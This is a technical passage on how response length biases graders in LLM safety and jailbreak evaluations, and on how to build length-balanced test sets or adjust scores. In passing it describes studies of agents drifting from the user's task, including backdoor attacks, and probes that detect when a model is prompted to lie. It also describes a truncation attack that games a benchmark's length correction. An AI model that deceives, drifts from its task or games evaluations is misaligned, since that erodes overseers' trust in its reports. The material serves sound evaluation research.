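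Opposite errors can even bring the correlation to zero. Suppose half of the short responses and half of the long ones are harmful. The grader has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% on short responses, and a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 30% on long ones. It flags 50% of the responses at both lengths, so r is 0, although its error rate is three times as high on the long ones. Non-linear effects can also cancel out. If a grader flags 10% of short responses, 50% of medium ones and 10% of long ones, and the three groups are equally large and evenly spaced in length, r is again 0.

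A large correlation between verdicts and length can reflect real differences in harm. In the 1,000-response example, even a perfect grader's verdicts would have a correlation of 0.50 with the length bin (numbered 1 to 3), because longer responses really are more often harmful. The requirement for quality-controlled samples is therefore essential. In safety grading, it would mean selecting responses that are equally harmful at every length, which takes trusted labels.

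Zhang and colleagues' result for refusals, r = 0.208, would narrowly fail the test. With 998 responses, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.15 to 0.27, so the judge could pass or fail because of sampling error alone. The comparison of terse and padded refusals measures the effect of length more directly.

The correlation is still useful as a quick screen, since a high value is a reason to investigate. A better pass criterion would limit how much the TPR and FPR may differ between length bins. The limit should depend on the comparison the evaluation has to support. An 8-point difference in FPR may be tolerable when one model is harmful in 10% of cases and another in 60%, but not when the two models' harmful rates are 5 points apart.

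## Deciding which length effects to remove

An audit can show that longer responses get higher risk scores without showing whether to correct for length. Correcting removes a distortion if the link comes from the grader's errors or from how the dataset was built. But it hides a real difference between models if length is a mediator, meaning that one model's responses are riskier because they are longer.

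The same grader can show both kinds of effect. In *Judging the Judges*, three judges tended to prefer answers padded with filler (bias scores of +0.24 to +0.44, where zero means no preference). They also preferred the complete answer to a truncated one in 88% to 100% of pairs. Removing every effect of length would also remove this correct preference for complete answers.

### Three estimands

An estimand is the exact quantity an evaluation is meant to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the two figures measure different things. The dispute over HarmBench's token limit is partly a disagreement about the estimand.

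For harm and length, there are three main candidates:

- Harm per response as deployed: how harmful is a model's average response at the length it normally writes?
- Harm at equal length: how harmful would each model's responses be if both models wrote responses of the same lengths?
- Harm per unit of text: how much harm is there per thousand words, or what share of the claims or steps are harmful?

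All three refer to true harm, so a grader's errors can distort estimates of any of them. A grader's length bias should therefore still be corrected when the evaluation measures harm as deployed.

Suppose two models each answer 100 harmful requests, and every label is correct. Short responses have 100 words and long ones have 400.

| | Terse model | Verbose model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful short responses | 4 of 80 (5%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |
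| Harmful long responses | 10 of 20 (50%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Harm per response as deployed | 14% | 32% |
| Harm at equal length | 27.5% | 20% |
| Harmful responses per 10,000 words | 8.8 | 9.4 |

The equal-length figures give short and long responses the same weight for both models, a method called standardisation. The verbose model does more harm as deployed, but the terse model is more harmful at each length. If one model were worse only at some lengths, the equal-length ranking would depend on the weights.

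The 18-point gap as deployed has two parts. If the terse model kept its own harmful rate at each length but wrote long responses as often as the verbose model, its overall rate would be 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 50% = 41%. Writing more long responses therefore adds 27 points to the gap, and the verbose model's lower rates at each length reduce it by 9 points. This assumes that the terse model's additional long responses would be as harmful as its existing ones, which may be false if it writes at length only for certain requests.

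The equal-length figure can also be misleading if the short responses are mostly refusals. The terse model would then refuse most requests, and equal weights would remove much of its credit for doing so. It is better to compare refusal rates first, then compliant answers at equal length.

The figure per 10,000 words is easy to change without making anyone safer. If the verbose model added 100 words of harmless text to each long response, its figure would fall from 9.4 to 7.6, below the terse model's, but it would still have produced 32 harmful responses.

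### The case for keeping length

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) built the grader in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* to measure how useful a response is to an attacker, and useful information often takes more words. Many earlier papers had counted any response without a refusal as a successful attack, even if it was vacuous or incoherent.

The published StrongREJECT formula rescales the convincingness and specificity ratings to run from 0 to 1. Two answers rated 4 out of 5 for convincingness would score 0.50 and 0.875 if their specificity ratings were 2 and 5. This difference is intentional, because the rubric treats specific information as part of the harm.

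To test the grader, Souly and colleagues collected 1,361 responses from four models under 17 jailbreak methods. Five people rated how fully each response had been jailbroken, and the median rating served as the standard. On a scale from 0 to 1, substring matching overrated responses by an average of 0.48, while the StrongREJECT rubric overrated them by 0.01. The rubric's ranking of the jailbreak methods had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human ranking, compared with −0.39 for substring matching.

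This is strong evidence against equating harm with the absence of a refusal. It is weaker evidence for the specificity rating in particular, because HarmBench's classifier gives only a yes-or-no verdict and still had a mean absolute error of 0.090, close to the rubric's 0.077. The published comparison also doesn't break down the errors by length, so the rubric could still overrate long answers.

Researchers still use the rubric, but not always to measure the same thing. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) uses the full score and describes specificity as how specific and detailed the harmful information is. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) runs the whole rubric but reports only the refusal item, so a rough outline and a complete procedure count the same if neither is a refusal. The rubric's wording also varies. Nguyen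 and colleagues tell the grader to give the higher rating when it is unsure, but the version that Zhang and colleagues use doesn't include this instruction. If graders are less sure about long answers, the instruction would raise the scores of those answers most.

Safety training gives another reason to keep length effects. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to limit the harmful content of its answers instead of only deciding whether to refuse. Under the policy, the test is whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. A question about how car thieves operate, for example, may get a broad overview of well-known methods but no targeted instructions. In biology, the paper links the danger directly to how detailed and actionable a response is. An evaluation that compared such models only at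 equal length could miss the improvement the training was meant to produce.

However, word count is a poor measure of dangerous detail. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, GPT-5 gives a long, safe response that declines to provide specifications for igniting fireworks, then lists relevant safety standards and offers other help. Graders increasingly check for the detail itself. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a benchmark for harmfulness graders, notes that recent criteria require a response to address the harmful request and contain enough actionable detail.

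Detail also has to be correct to be useful, so a long answer full of plausible mistakes can look more harmful than it is. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) splits responses into ordered steps and checks whether each is valid. This method reclassified many apparent jailbreaks as failures and lowered the false positive rate on one diagnostic set by 14.9 percentage points.

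### The case for removing length

A model's usual response length is easy to change, so a safety ranking that depends on it may not last. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that, in comparisons graded for quality, a version of GPT-4 beat its own standard answers 22.9% of the time when told to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. Controlling for length narrowed the range to 41.9% to 51.6%.

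Dubois and colleagues call length an "undesirable mediator" and ask what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. This equal-length estimand is a controlled direct effect, the effect of changing the model while holding length fixed. Whether a mediator is undesirable depends on what the benchmark is supposed to reward, so data can't establish it.

In safety testing, the best argument for comparing two models at equal length is that attackers can ask for more detail. If the terser model gives only an outline, it may give the full procedure after one follow-up request. Its low rate of harm as deployed would then mostly reflect its default style. Researchers can test this by asking both models for full detail and grading the new responses. This changes length directly, so researchers don't have to assume that a model's rare long answers show what its other answers would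 look like if they were longer.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* makes a more general argument for removal. It treats the quality of a response as the sum of desirability, which it defines as independent of length, and information mass, which it defines as dependent on length. Desirability is the probability that an annotator accepts the response, and it depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the response. The paper estimates it with conditional entropy, which measures how unpredictable the text is given the instruction.

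The researchers tested the split on 805 ordinary instructions. They had GPT-4 write answers that were biased, inconsistent, illogical, verbose or toxic, while keeping information mass similar. These answers all won far fewer than half of their comparisons with GPT-4's normal answers. Copying an answer three times, which adds length but no information, also lowered its win rate. The researchers then varied information mass by asking for concise or detailed answers. The concise answers won 16% of comparisons and the detailed ones won 66%.

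Human raters showed a similar pattern. They preferred the concise answers in 10.8% of comparisons with normal answers, but in 29.6% of comparisons with reference answers of similar length. Much of the concise answers' disadvantage therefore came from their being shorter or containing less information.

The researchers also use these ratings to criticise Dubois and colleagues' correction, which gives the concise answers a win rate of 35.2%, far above the human figure of 10.8%. Most of this gap arises because the correction estimates a preference at equal length, while the human figure comes from answers of unequal length. The human figure for answers of similar length, 29.6%, is a fairer standard, and the correction is within six points of it. Across the three kinds of answer tested, using human ratings of similar-length answers reduces the largest gap between the correction and the human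 ratings from 24.4 points to 9.5.

### Whether the split applies to risk

The split between desirability and information mass works best for risks such as insults. A slur can be just as offensive in a short response as in a long one, so it makes sense to treat toxicity as separate from length. The split works less well for dangerous instructions because their danger comes from the information they contain. Holding information mass fixed would remove part of the harm that a safety evaluation is meant to measure.

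The experiments don't show that toxicity is independent of length either. The researchers asked for toxic answers at a roughly constant information mass and measured how often a judge preferred them. They did not grade the answers for risk or vary the length of toxic ones. They define desirability as independent of length, but some of their results fit that definition poorly. As GPT-4's answers grew from an average of 146 words to 708, the win rate rose from 20.7% to 71.2%. At 913 words it fell to 67.0%, although the estimated information mass was still rising. The researchers suggest that very long answers become less desirable, for instance because they are less consistent.

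Conditional entropy also counts harmless information, so a long explanation of why a request is dangerous could have the same information mass as a working procedure. Adding the two components would also give a long refusal points for information. StrongREJECT avoids this by multiplying its score by zero when the response is a refusal.

For safety grading, it would be more useful to separate harmful information from the rest of the response. An evaluation of deployed harm should keep the effect of additional harmful information on the score. Any correction should target score changes caused by the other text.

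### How the type of harm matters

How much detail a response needs before it is harmful depends on the type of harm. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare categories of harmful request in *ECHO* and suggest that harassment tends to be short and contextual, while cybercrime and chemical or biological requests call for detailed instructions. They did not measure response length, so this is an interpretation of their results. It is plausible because a threat can do its full harm in one sentence, while one sentence about a complicated procedure is usually of little use to an attacker.

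If a grader gives longer threats higher risk scores, the reason may be further abuse in the added words, but length bias is a serious possibility. For procedural requests, risk scores are expected to rise somewhat with the length of the answer, and removing the whole increase would make the most detailed answers look too safe. An evaluation that covers both kinds of harm should report them separately, because a length correction that suits one could be wrong for the other.

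The size of the grader's own errors also has to be estimated on the dataset being evaluated. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested four judges on six datasets that were not about safety. Accuracy generally fell with length on three datasets, but the pattern varied on the other three. A correction estimated on one dataset may therefore add errors on another.

### Choosing by the use of the evaluation

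The estimand should follow from the decision that the evaluation has to inform.

| Use of the evaluation | Estimand | Treatment of length |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to release a model, or comparing two products | Harm per response as deployed | Keep real differences in length and correct the grader's errors |
| Finding out whether models differ in more than verbosity | Harm at equal length | Compare refusal rates first, then compliant answers of similar length |
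| Checking whether a grader or guard responds to content | Harm at equal length | Give harmful and safe items the same distribution of lengths |
| Estimating how much harmful material reviewers will find in a large body of text | Harm per unit of text | Divide by words or claims, and report the worst passages separately |

For a release decision, the tests should also include requests for more detail, since real users can make them. Harm per unit of text is unsuitable for this decision because padding a response lowers it.

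When it is unclear whether a length effect is real, human annotators can mark the usable harmful content in short and long responses. If the longer responses contain more of it, the effect belongs in an estimate of deployed harm. If they score higher without containing more of it, the excess is a grading error and should be removed whatever the estimand.

Evaluators can report two estimands when both matter. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) does this for answer quality by reporting both standard and length-controlled scores on the Arena-Hard-v2 benchmark. For safety, evaluators should fix the main estimand before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, in the example, the verbose model's developer could report only the equal-length figures and the terse model's developer only the deployed ones, and each could claim to have the safer model.

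## Building a length-balanced evaluation set

To test whether a grader responds to content, evaluators can match the length distributions of the harmful and safe responses. A grader that relies only on length then does no better than chance. Evaluators can't use this set to estimate how often a deployed model causes harm, because they chose what share of the responses are harmful.

Evaluators can select from the responses they have or generate new ones. Selecting takes less work, but it discards data and can't supply lengths that the original collection lacks.

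### Equal label counts in each length bin

Stratified sampling is the simplest way to select the responses. The evaluator sorts them into length bins (the strata) and counts the harmful and safe ones in each bin. The smaller count sets how many responses of each label to draw at random from that bin. Statisticians have long compared groups within strata, and *The Effectiveness of Adjustment by Subclassification in Removing Bias in Observational Studies* (Cochran, 1968) analyses how much imbalance remains.

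For the 1,000 responses in the audit example, the result is:

| Length | Harmful | Safe | Pairs kept | Harmful lost | Safe lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25 | 475 | 25 | 0 | 450 |
| Medium | 90 | 210 | 90 | 0 | 120 |
| Long | 120 | 80 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| All | 235 | 765 | 195 | 40 | 570 |

The balanced set has 390 responses, and the length bin predicts harm with an AUROC of 0.50, down from 0.81 in the original set. The share of short responses fell from 50% to 13%, while the share of long responses rose from 20% to 41%.

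An evaluator who wants every length to count equally could draw 25 responses of each label from every bin, but this would leave only 150 responses. The sample can't be larger because there are only 25 short harmful responses, and finding more takes a lot of labelling. If 5% of short responses are harmful, the evaluator would have to label about 2,000 of them to find 100 harmful ones. For medium responses, where 30% are harmful, labelling about 330 would be enough.

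### What balancing does to precision

Precision is the share of flagged responses that really are harmful. It depends on prevalence, the share of all responses that are harmful, as well as on the grader's error rates. With prevalence π,

precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR].

Balancing raises the prevalence from 23.5% to 50%. The table shows how this affects the results for the hypothetical grader from the audit example, assuming its error rates within each bin stay the same. The last column shows the results after weighting the balanced responses to bring the prevalence back to 23.5%.

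| | Original set | Balanced set | Balanced set, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 23.5% | 50% | 23.5% |
| TPR | 86% | 84% | 84% |
| FPR | 7% | 17% | 17% |
| Accuracy | 91% | 83% | 83% |
| Precision | 79% | 83% | 60% |

Precision rises only from 79% to 83% because two larger changes partly cancel out. At a prevalence of 50%, the grader's original TPR and FPR would give a precision of 92%. But balancing removed most of the short safe responses, which the grader rarely flags. Long responses now make up a larger share of the safe group, so the FPR more than doubles and precision falls to 83%.

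To restore the original prevalence, the evaluator gives each harmful response a weight of 0.235/0.5 = 0.47 and each safe response a weight of 0.765/0.5 = 1.53. The lengths stay balanced because all responses with the same label have the same weight. The resulting precision of 60% is the precision the grader would have if 23.5% of responses were harmful and length carried no information about harm.

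To recover the original precision of 79%, an evaluator has to weight each label in each bin separately, by the original count divided by the number kept. A short safe response then has a weight of 475/25 = 19, and a long harmful one has a weight of 120/80 = 1.5. These weights also restore the original link between length and harm. Because each short safe response counts as 19, a single grading decision can noticeably change the estimate. The estimated precision is 82% if the grader flags none of the 25 short safe responses and 76% if it flags one. An evaluator who can run the grader on all 1,000 responses should calculate the original precision directly.

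### Imbalance within a wide bin

Equal counts in a bin don't guarantee equal lengths. Suppose the medium bin runs from 100 to 300 words and its responses split like this:

| Words | Harmful | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| 100–199 | 20 | 150 |
| 200–300 | 70 | 60 |

If the evaluator keeps all 90 harmful responses and draws 90 safe ones at random, about 64 of the safe ones will come from the lower half of the bin, compared with only 20 of the harmful ones. Knowing which half a response falls in would then predict harm with an AUROC of 0.75, even though the bin has equal numbers of safe and harmful responses. Splitting the bin at 200 words removes most of this length imbalance and leaves 20 + 60 = 80 pairs instead of 90.

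By Cochran's calculations, three equally filled bins remove about 79% of the difference in average length between two groups, and five remove about 90%, if both groups have roughly normal distributions that aren't far apart. Response lengths are often badly skewed, with refusals bunched at the short end, so the evaluator should check the lengths within each bin.

### One-to-one matching with a caliper

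The evaluator can also pair individual responses instead of using bins. Each harmful response gets the unused safe response closest to it in length, as long as the gap is below a set maximum, called a caliper. The evaluator drops every response left unpaired. Cochran and Rubin (1973) compared calipers of different widths in *Controlling Bias in Observational Studies*. A narrow caliper gives closer matches but leaves more responses unpaired.

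A caliper, the largest length difference allowed within a matched pair, usually works better as a percentage than as a fixed number of words. A 20-word gap is large between responses of 40 and 60 words but trivial between responses of 600 and 620. With a 10% limit, a 200-word harmful response could be paired with a safe response of 180 to 220 words.

The order of pairing can affect how many responses are kept. Suppose two harmful responses have 200 and 220 words, two safe ones have 188 and 209, and the caliper is 15 words. If the evaluator starts with the 200-word response and takes the closest match, it is paired with the 209-word response, and the 220-word response has no partner within the caliper. Pairing 200 with 188 and 220 with 209 keeps all four. Optimal matching software finds such pairings, but starting with the responses that have the fewest possible partners often works nearly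 as well.

Even when paired responses are closely matched in length, a judge can still use length to pick out the harmful one. If every harmful response is exactly five words longer than its partner, length may barely predict harmfulness across the whole set, but the longer response in each pair is always the harmful one. This matters most for judges that see both responses at once. The harmful response should therefore be the longer one in about half of the pairs.

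Allowing a safe response to appear in several pairs would keep the 40 long harmful responses that the example drops. The FPR for long responses would still be calculated from the same 80 safe ones, so reusing them adds no information about false alarms.

### Matching on source, topic and refusal status

Length may be linked to harm partly because of where the responses came from or what they are about. Coarsened exact matching, which Iacus, King and Porro (2012) set out in *Causal Inference without Balance Checking*, balances several variables together. For a safety dataset, the procedure is:

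1. Divide length into bins, and group similar topics and sources if there are too many to treat separately.
2. Put each response in a cell defined by its length bin, source, topic and refusal status.
3. Drop every cell that contains only harmful or only safe responses.
4. In the remaining cells, draw equal numbers of each label, or keep everything and use weights to make the two labels count equally.

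The evaluator should choose the groupings before running any grader, since a different choice keeps different responses and may favour a different grader.

Each added variable makes the cells smaller. With three length bins, four sources and six topics, there are 72 cells, so the 235 harmful responses in the example would average just over three per cell. In many cells, all the responses would have the same label. An evaluator with so little data has to use broader groups or match on fewer variables.

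Refusal status is a special problem because refusals are normally all safe, so step 3 removes them all. In the audit example, 500 of the 1,000 responses were refusals. Matching only the compliant answers by length gives 25 short, 90 medium and 70 long pairs, 185 in total. That is only ten fewer than matching on length alone gives, because the original set had far more short and medium safe responses than matching required.

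A set without refusals is a better test of whether a grader can distinguish harmful answers from safe ones. But it can't be used to measure how often the grader wrongly flags refusals, so the evaluator should also grade a sample of refusals and report the false positive rate on them separately.

### When one label has no responses of a given length

If a dataset has harmful responses longer than 500 words but no safe responses that long, no selection or weighting method can balance that range. The simplest solution is to limit the matched comparison to lengths where both labels occur, and to state this limit with the results.

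Alternatively, the evaluator can collect the missing responses. Detailed answers to benign questions on the same topics would supply long safe examples, and terse answers to harmful requests would supply short harmful ones. But if all the new responses come from a different model, its style may become a new clue to the label. Having that model write both harmful and safe responses of all lengths reduces this risk.

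### Generating pairs of similar length

Balancing lengths while building the dataset avoids much of this loss. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of high-stakes messages, where an AI system's response could have serious real-world consequences, and low-stakes counterparts. They used it to train probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations.

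GPT-4o first wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, with an instruction to keep them similar in length. It then wrote a message for each situation. The instructions asked for two messages that were as similar as possible and had roughly the same number of words, at one of four target lengths. Tone, language and style also varied. The final dataset contains 8,000 messages:

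| Target length | Messages |
|---|---|
| About 20 words | 2,940 |
| About 50 words | 2,359 |
| About 100 words | 1,664 |
| About 200 words | 1,037 |

Asking for similar lengths doesn't guarantee them, and the published counts don't separate high-stakes from low-stakes messages. McKenzie and colleagues also removed messages that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous or labelled with low confidence. This filtering could have upset the balance, because it can remove one message of a pair and keep the other.

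They also tested whether a probe trained on messages of one length worked on messages of other lengths. For example, a probe trained only on messages of about 20 words had to classify messages of about 200 words. The change in length had no significant effect on accuracy. Because the training messages were all of similar length, the probe had little opportunity to learn that longer messages are riskier, so its success at other lengths must have come from something else. Evaluators could run the same test on guard models.

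The probes' average AUROC was above 0.99 on held-out synthetic messages but about 0.92 on six other datasets, whose average lengths ranged from 23 to 804 tokens. On a collection of social-media statements about mental health, the probes often raised false alarms on very short statements that lacked context, such as "What's the schedule?", so training on varied lengths didn't prevent length-related errors on new data. Since the texts are mostly user messages, the findings may not carry over fully to graders of model responses.

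### Pairs that share a scenario

For AI agents, the unit of evaluation is often a trajectory, the full record of user requests, tool calls, results and replies. For *ATBench*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) made safe and unsafe versions of trajectories from the same scenario. The agent fails when it meets the risk in the unsafe version, while in the safe version the risk is absent or the agent handles it correctly. The 503 safe and 497 unsafe trajectories average 9.01 turns and about 3,950 tokens overall.

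Using the same scenario for safe and unsafe trajectories helps keep the topic constant, but their lengths may still differ. One published safe example ends when the agent notices a suspicious tool output and stops. An unsafe agent in the same position would continue, adding more tool calls and results. If this is common, unsafe trajectories will be longer, and a grader could use length to predict the label. The benchmark's overall averages don't show whether this happens because they combine the two labels.

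He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, report a closer match. They study agents that drift from the user's task while each step still looks reasonable. One of their benchmarks pairs 108 benign trajectories with 108 drifting ones. The trajectories in each pair share a task and first steps, then diverge at a marked point. Both groups total 531 steps, and the totals also match within each of four attack types. For instance, the 34 backdoor pairs have 164 steps on each side.

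Equal step totals mean that the benign and drifting trajectories have the same average number of steps. The two trajectories in a pair may still differ in length, since a pair with four benign and six drifting steps could offset another with six benign and four drifting. Steps also vary in size, so a grader could still respond to longer commands.

One score that He and colleagues tested offers a partial check. They asked a language model to rate each command only on surface features, such as length, special characters and readability, and to ignore its meaning. With each of three models as the rater, this score separated drifting from benign steps with AUROCs of 0.47, 0.52 and 0.56, all close to chance.

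However, the analysis labelled every step of a drifting trajectory as drifting, including the early steps it shared with its benign partner. These shared steps pull the AUROC towards 0.5. If they made up half the steps, an AUROC of about 0.62 on the rest would give 0.56 overall. Counting the tokens after the trajectories diverge would be a more direct test.

### Padding and its artifact

Another way to equalise length is to add neutral text to the shorter items. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) did this when studying whether a model's hidden states reveal that it is lying. Its main measure, residual rank, is how much of the structure in those states lies outside the eight strongest directions. Residual rank can rise with length, and the prompts that asked for a lie were longer than the honest ones because they contained roleplay instructions.

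To check this, Nyoma put repeated "Note:" tokens in front of the honest prompts until they were as long as the prompts asking for a lie. The test used 20 geographical facts and one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Padding raised the average score of the honest prompts from 0.160 to 0.179, while the prompts asking for a lie averaged 0.238. The prompt asking for a lie still scored higher for all 20 facts.

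The gap between the averages shrank by about a quarter, from 0.078 to 0.059, so part of the original difference may have come from length. Most of the gap remained, which is evidence that length doesn't explain all of it. But repeating one token probably adds less structure to the hidden states than the same number of ordinary words. Padding the honest prompts with a harmless roleplay instruction of the same length would be a stricter control.

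The filler also creates an artifact because it appears only in honest prompts. A classifier trained on this data could separate the two groups perfectly by looking for "Note:". This artifact can't explain why lies had higher residual rank, since padding moved the honest scores closer to the lies' scores, but it would be a serious flaw in a training or test set for a guard model.

Similarly, if an evaluator lengthens refusals with general remarks about safety, those remarks become a sign that a response is safe. To keep filler from identifying either label, the evaluator can add the same kind to both, for instance by lengthening half of the harmful responses and half of the safe ones, and then match on the final length. Long padded responses are still unusual text, so the evaluator should check results on them against results on naturally long responses.

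### Odd cases and other shortcuts

Matching on length alone tends to select unusual responses. Suppose most of the harmful answers in a dataset are longer than 150 words, but only 30 of its 1,000 refusals are. All 30 may end up in the matched set. A refusal that long may have an elaborate explanation, or it may start to provide what the user asked for. If five of the 30 contain harmful help and are mislabeled, the error rate is 0.5% among all the refusals but 17% among the long ones. A grader that labels those five correctly would be marked wrong on them.

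Short harmful answers can also be unusual. Some may contain one dangerous fact, while others are incomplete or stop at the token limit. A low TPR on these answers doesn't show how the grader would treat a well-written short answer.

Matching also leaves other differences between the labels. In the 390-response example, about 55 of the 195 safe responses would be refusals, and none of the harmful ones would. The problem is worst in the short bin, where 93% of the safe responses were refusals. A guard that flagged every short response that lacked refusal wording would catch all the short harmful answers and wrongly flag only about 7% of the safe ones. The same rule would score well at any length where most safe responses are refusals, even though it doesn't assess harm.

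Individual words can also be shortcuts. McKenzie and colleagues tried to remove messages with telltale words from their dataset, yet a classifier that used only which words a message contained reached 88.9% accuracy on the training data. "Crisis" and "emergency" suggested high stakes, while "minor" and "whiskers" suggested low stakes. Such words could mislead the probe too. It classified a question about taking a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but as low-stakes once the researchers removed "emergency". The probe still did far better than a classifier based on word statistics on the outside datasets, so it had learned more than vocabulary.

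### Checking the matched set

The evaluator should first recalculate the length-only baseline with exact counts, because a baseline calculated from the matching bins will be 0.50 by construction. The calculation is worth repeating in tokens, words and characters, since two responses with equal word counts can differ in the other two. With 195 responses of each label, an AUROC between about 0.44 and 0.56 is usually consistent with chance. A result of 0.53 is therefore not a concern, but 0.60 suggests that the bins or caliper are too wide.

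AUROC can miss a cluster of harmful responses at middling lengths, so the evaluator can also train a small model that predicts the label from length without assuming that risk rises or falls steadily, then test it on held-out responses. A second small model, trained only on the words, can show whether vocabulary has become an easier shortcut than length. Both responses in a pair should go on the same side of the train-test split, because their shared scenario or wording could otherwise leak information about the test items.

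If human annotators change many labels when they recheck the longest refusals and the shortest harmful answers, the evaluator should repeat the matching, because the quotas will have changed.

Random selection adds uncertainty. In the original example, the grader wrongly flagged 10 of the 475 short safe responses. A random draw of 25 has a 58% chance of including none of those 10, which would make the grader's FPR on short responses look like zero. Repeating the draw many times shows how much the results vary with the sample, and averaging them makes use of responses that a single draw would discard.

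Finally, the evaluator should run the grader on the harmful responses that matching removed. In the example, the 40 removed responses are a random third of the long harmful ones, so the grader's TPR on them should be similar to its TPR on the 80 that remain. With a caliper, the removed responses are more likely to be the longest ones. If the grader's TPR on them is much lower, a good result on the matched set doesn't extend to responses of that length.

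## Adjusting scores and graders when the data are fixed

Matching leaves out some responses, so an evaluator who has to use every response in a fixed set can adjust the scores instead. Standardisation, weighting and regression estimate what each model's flagged rate would be at equal length. Error-rate correction estimates how often a model's responses are actually harmful, and it can keep real differences in length. The choice of method depends on which of these rates the evaluator wants to estimate.

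### Standardising to a common mix of lengths

Suppose two models each answer 500 requests, and a grader flags 4% of each model's short responses and 16% of its long ones. The terse model's responses are 80% short and the verbose model's are 20% short. Their overall flagged rates are

- terse model: 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 16% = 6.4%
- verbose model: 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 16% = 13.6%

Standardisation compares both models on the same mix of lengths. If r_s is a model's flagged rate in length stratum s, and w_s is that stratum's share of the chosen mix, the standardised rate is the sum of w_s × r_s over all strata. With a 50/50 mix, both models have a standardised rate of 10%, so the whole gap of 7.2 points came from the difference in their length mixes.

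The 10% depends on the mix of lengths, and a different mix could give any value from 4% to 16%, so a report should state the weights. Pooling the lengths of all the models is a natural way to set them, but then every score changes when someone adds a model. A fixed, published mix avoids this.

The method assumes that the terse model's 100 long responses show what its other responses would be like if they were longer. It also gives those 100 responses more weight, which raises the standard error of the terse model's rate from 1.1 to 1.9 points. It doesn't correct the grader's mistakes, so if most flags on long responses are false alarms, 10% is too high for both models.

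### Weighting individual responses

Evaluators can get the same result by weighting each response by its length category's share of the target mix divided by that category's share of the model's own output. The terse model's short responses get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and its long ones 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted flagged rate is again 10%. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting because a response counts for more if its length is improbable for that model.

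Weighting can balance topic and source along with length, without sorting responses into bins. The evaluator trains a small classifier to estimate the probability e that a response with given features came from model A rather than model B. The evaluator then weights each response from A by 1/e and each response from B by 1/(1 − e), which makes both sets resemble the pooled set of responses. This works only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate and both models produce every kind of response.

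Extreme weights are the main danger. If only two of the terse model's 500 responses were long, each would have a weight of 0.5/0.004 = 125, and together they would have half of the total weight. With 4% of the short responses flagged, the weighted rate would be 2% if the grader flagged neither long response, 27% if it flagged one and 52% if it flagged both.

The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is low when a few responses carry much of the weight. It is 320 for the original terse model and only 8 for the one with two long responses. Capping the weights makes the estimate more stable but changes what it estimates. With a cap of 10, the two long responses would make up 7% of the total weight instead of the intended 50%. Comparing the models only over lengths that both produce is usually better. Standardisation has the same weakness, but it is easier to overlook because the analyst doesn't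 have to calculate the weight of 125.

### The regression behind length-controlled AlpacaEval

Regression uses all lengths at once by assuming a particular shape for the effect of length. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, and an LLM judge gives the probability that the model's answer is better. Dubois and colleagues fit these verdicts with

P(win) = logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ tanh(Δ/σ) + (ψₘ − ψ_b)γₓ].

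The first term is the difference in strength between model m and baseline b. In the second, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, σ is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function makes each additional increase in length matter less, so a difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a difference of two counts as 0.96. The last term accounts for the difficulty of instruction x.

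After fitting the model, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predicted win probabilities. For example, a model might win 60% of comparisons, which is 0.41 in log-odds. If its answers were one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and φ were 0.5, length would account for 0.38 of that 0.41, and the corrected win rate would be about 51%.

Dubois and colleagues compared the regression with two simpler corrections. One divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. The other averages two win rates, one for answers longer than the baseline's and one for shorter answers, which is a form of standardisation.

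| Metric | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation with verbosity prompts | Gain from truncation attack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Regression | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Division by a function of length | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Average over longer and shorter answers | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of people who compare two anonymous answers. The rise in correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 was measured on 38 models and has a p-value of 0.07, so it could be due to chance. The fall in variation is more relevant to length bias, because the variation measures how much a model's score changes when its developer asks for concise or detailed answers.

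The truncation attack shows how a developer could exploit the correction. The researchers cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only some that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to the answers' short length, and the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced this to 12.2%. The averaging method did worst because a few good answers could determine the win rate of a whole stratum.

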